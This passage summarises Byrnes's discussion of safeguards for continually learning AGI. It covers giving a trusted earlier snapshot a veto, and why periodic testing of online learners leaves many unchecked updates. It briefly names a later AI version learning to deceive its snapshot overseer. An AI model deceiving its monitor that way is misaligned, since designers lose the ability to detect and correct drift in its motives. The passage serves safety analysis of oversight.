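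One possible safeguard is to keep a snapshot of the AI from a time when its designers trusted it, and give the snapshot a veto over some of the later version's decisions. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea but sees two weaknesses. The later version may have learned enough to deceive the snapshot. It may also have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back. The designers could not tell from a disagreement alone which version was right.

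Batch updates make regular checks easier because designers can test each new version before anyone uses it. Designers can also test an online learner at intervals and restore an old version if something has gone wrong, but the learner keeps changing between tests. If it makes 10,000 updates a day and they test it weekly, it may be acting on up to 70,000 unchecked updates.

Byrnes doubts that developers could build AGI without continual learning or something with similar effects, so he doesn't conclude that they should do without it. He compares a person who lacked continual learning to someone with complete amnesia for new events. He thinks any substitute that let a system build on its own discoveries would raise much the same doubts about whether the system's motives would last.
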